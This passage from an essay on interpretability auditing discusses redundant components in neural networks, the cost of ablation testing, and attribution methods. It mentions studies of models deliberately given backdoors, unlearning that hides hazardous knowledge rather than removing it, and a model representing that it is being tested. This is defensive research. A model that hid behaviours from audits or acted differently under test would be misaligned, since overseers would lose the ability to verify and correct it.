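Cammarata also retrained an improved version of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The neurons were interpretable at every size. In smaller versions, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This fits the prediction, at least in image models, that wider networks use their extra neurons to represent specific features.

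However, a neuron with only one function may share it with many other neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarizes a companion study in which facts were spread over several neurons but still interpretable. A behaviour spread this way would be easy to interpret, yet would persist if any one neuron were removed.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recounts another result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the same share applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the remaining 8% would still be about 105,000 neurons on each token. Many of them presumably do general work, but an auditor would still not have a short list of the neurons behind a particular answer.

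Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

### The cost of testing groups

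An auditor who suspects redundancy has to remove components in groups, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly. The last column assumes ten tests a second.

| Components removed together, out of 1,000 | Possible groups | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 14 hours |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 192 days |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 131 years |

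Kimi K3's 82,432 routed experts form about 3.4 billion pairs, but only 1,472 experts run on a given token, and these form about 1.1 million pairs. Limiting the search to the experts that the router selected therefore reduces the number of pairs about 3,000-fold, although it excludes experts that would run only if a selected expert were unavailable.

Testing larger groups at random takes far fewer tests than testing every pair. Suppose two of the 1,000 components can each do a job alone. If an auditor removes 100 random components at a time, each test has about a 1% chance of removing both, and 300 tests give a 95% chance of doing so at least once. With three interchangeable components, the same 95% chance would take about 3,100 tests.

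Removing a tenth of a model's components may damage everything it does, so to detect the loss of one behaviour, the auditor also has to measure the damage to unrelated tasks. When a group of components seems to matter, the auditor can restore parts of it until only the necessary components are missing.

### Ways to narrow the search

Gradient-based scores estimate every component's effect without removing each one:

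estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × gradient

The gradient is the change in the output for a small change in the component. Suppose two components each supply 1, but the output cannot rise above 1. At the starting point, a small change in either makes no difference, so both have a gradient and a score of zero. This is the overdetermination Mueller described.

Averaging the gradient over a path solves this case. If both components rise together from 0 to 1, the output changes during the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each component gets credit for half of the output. But a backup that is equally inactive on the original and replacement prompts still scores zero, because its value doesn't change between them. To detect it, the auditor would have to remove the main component and calculate the scores again.

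Learned masks adjust many on/off switches together, so they can find components that work only as a group. However, the usual penalty on circuit size favors dropping redundant causes. If two components each contribute 4.5 and the threshold is 4, the mask would keep one and discard the other. An auditor who wants to disable the behaviour should instead train the mask to find the smallest set whose removal makes the answer fail. That set would contain both components here, or twenty of the hundred weak ones in the voting example. Training can still settle on a set that isn't the smallest, or one that breaks the model in general.

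Features reduce the search by grouping neurons that act together. At about a hundred active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 features and about 2 million pairs. If pruning leaves 200 features, the auditor can test all 19,900 pairs in about half an hour at the same speed. However, the auditor will miss causes in the error nodes, the frozen attention patterns and the pruned features.

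Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as backdoors. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. It also showed that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a new behaviour may not have its own new components.

### What each trend predicts for an auditor

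One ratio makes many of the predictions about redundancy testable:

redundancy ratio = damage from removing a group ÷ sum of the damage from removing each member alone

A ratio near 1 means the effects add up, while a higher ratio means members of the group compensate for one another. In the billion-parameter training study, for example, the ratio for eight early heads fell from about 36 partway through training to 1.2 at the end.

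The ratio measures redundancy, not the number of contributors. If the auditor measures the score, a hundred contributions of 0.05 have a ratio of 1, even though no single one is necessary for the answer. So the auditor also needs to know the largest effect of any single ablation, and should compare each group with random groups from the same layers.

The table gives the predictions, some of which rest on theory alone.

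| Trend | What a one-component test would miss | What a group test would catch | Would the finding carry over to a compressed copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | Backups that form without dropout | Heads that can do the same job | No prediction from this trend |
| Mostly single-pass training | Spare copies of common or repeated material | Those copies, with few for obscure facts if the model is full | No prediction from this trend |
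| Greater width, if used for copies | Contributions below the cut-off | Their combined effect | Less likely, because large models compensate less for rounding |
| Greater width, if used for dedicated units | Little | Little more than the single tests | Needs a check for rounding damage |
| More experts | Similar neurons in other experts | Their combined effect, if the auditor groups neurons by function | Unlikely if compression deletes or merges the experts involved |
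| Distillation into a shallower student | Backups in the teacher, fewer in the student | The teacher's backups | No, the student needs its own audit |
| Distillation at equal size | Mechanisms from different specialists, if the model keeps them | Specialist mechanisms that can replace one another | Unknown |
| Rounding after training | Much the same as in the original | Much the same as in the original | The main route probably would at 4 bits, but exact feature levels might not |
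| Rounding during training | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if the auditor tests the weights that users run |

In the released Pythia pairs, the redundancy ratio should be the same or lower in the version trained without dropout. A clearly higher ratio in that version would undermine the argument that dropout creates spare copies. To test the effect of repeated data, an auditor could compare facts from documents that appeared once in training with similar facts from documents that appeared many times. If the capacity argument is right, the repeated facts should have a higher ratio.

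Testing the effect of width requires a series of models that differ in width but not in depth. If the extra width holds copies of existing components, the largest effect of ablating any single component should shrink as the models grow wider, while the combined effect of ablating the strongest hundred should stay large. If the extra width holds units dedicated to particular tasks, ablating one unit should do more damage to its own task and less to others.

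For mixture-of-experts models, the auditor should run each test twice, once skipping the expert and once barring the router from choosing it, because a backup expert runs only in the second case. The auditor should also test whole groups of similar neurons across experts together, since each neuron may be specific to the behaviour but replaceable.

The ratio should be lower in a shallower student than in its teacher. The same groups should stand out in a rounded copy as in the original. If they don't, the original audit no longer applies to the copy.

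### Whether an audit has to find the components

Diffuse causation is a serious obstacle to an audit meant to rule out a behaviour. An auditor who finds and removes one circuit can't conclude that the behaviour is gone, because other parts of the model may also produce it. Testing every group of components is impossible, and the shortcuts tend to miss weak, redundant or inactive causes. A search that finds no remaining cause is therefore limited evidence that none exists, especially if the behaviour appears only on rare prompts.

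The argument for auditing directions and features instead is that the residual stream sums the components' outputs. A hundred contributions of 0.05 along one direction give the same total as five of 1.0, so an auditor who reads the direction doesn't need to know how many components produced it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens works this way, using one linear map per layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

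An auditor can also change a direction to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. In that work, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and looked at how its behaviour changed. They could do this without first tracing which components produced those representations.

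But a plan may also be diffuse because it occupies several directions, layers or tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered possible for the rhyme. An auditor who reads the model at only one point could then miss the plan, and changing the model there might not work. The auditor also has to recognize what a direction means, and an incorrect description could mislead the investigation.

Knowing where a behaviour comes from matters most when a developer says that training has removed it. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. Examining individual neurons helped show how this happened. Low scores on a test of that knowledge would have suggested that the methods had worked. An auditor may be able to detect an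 active behaviour from a direction alone, but to confirm that a model has lost an ability, the auditor must search for components that could restore it.
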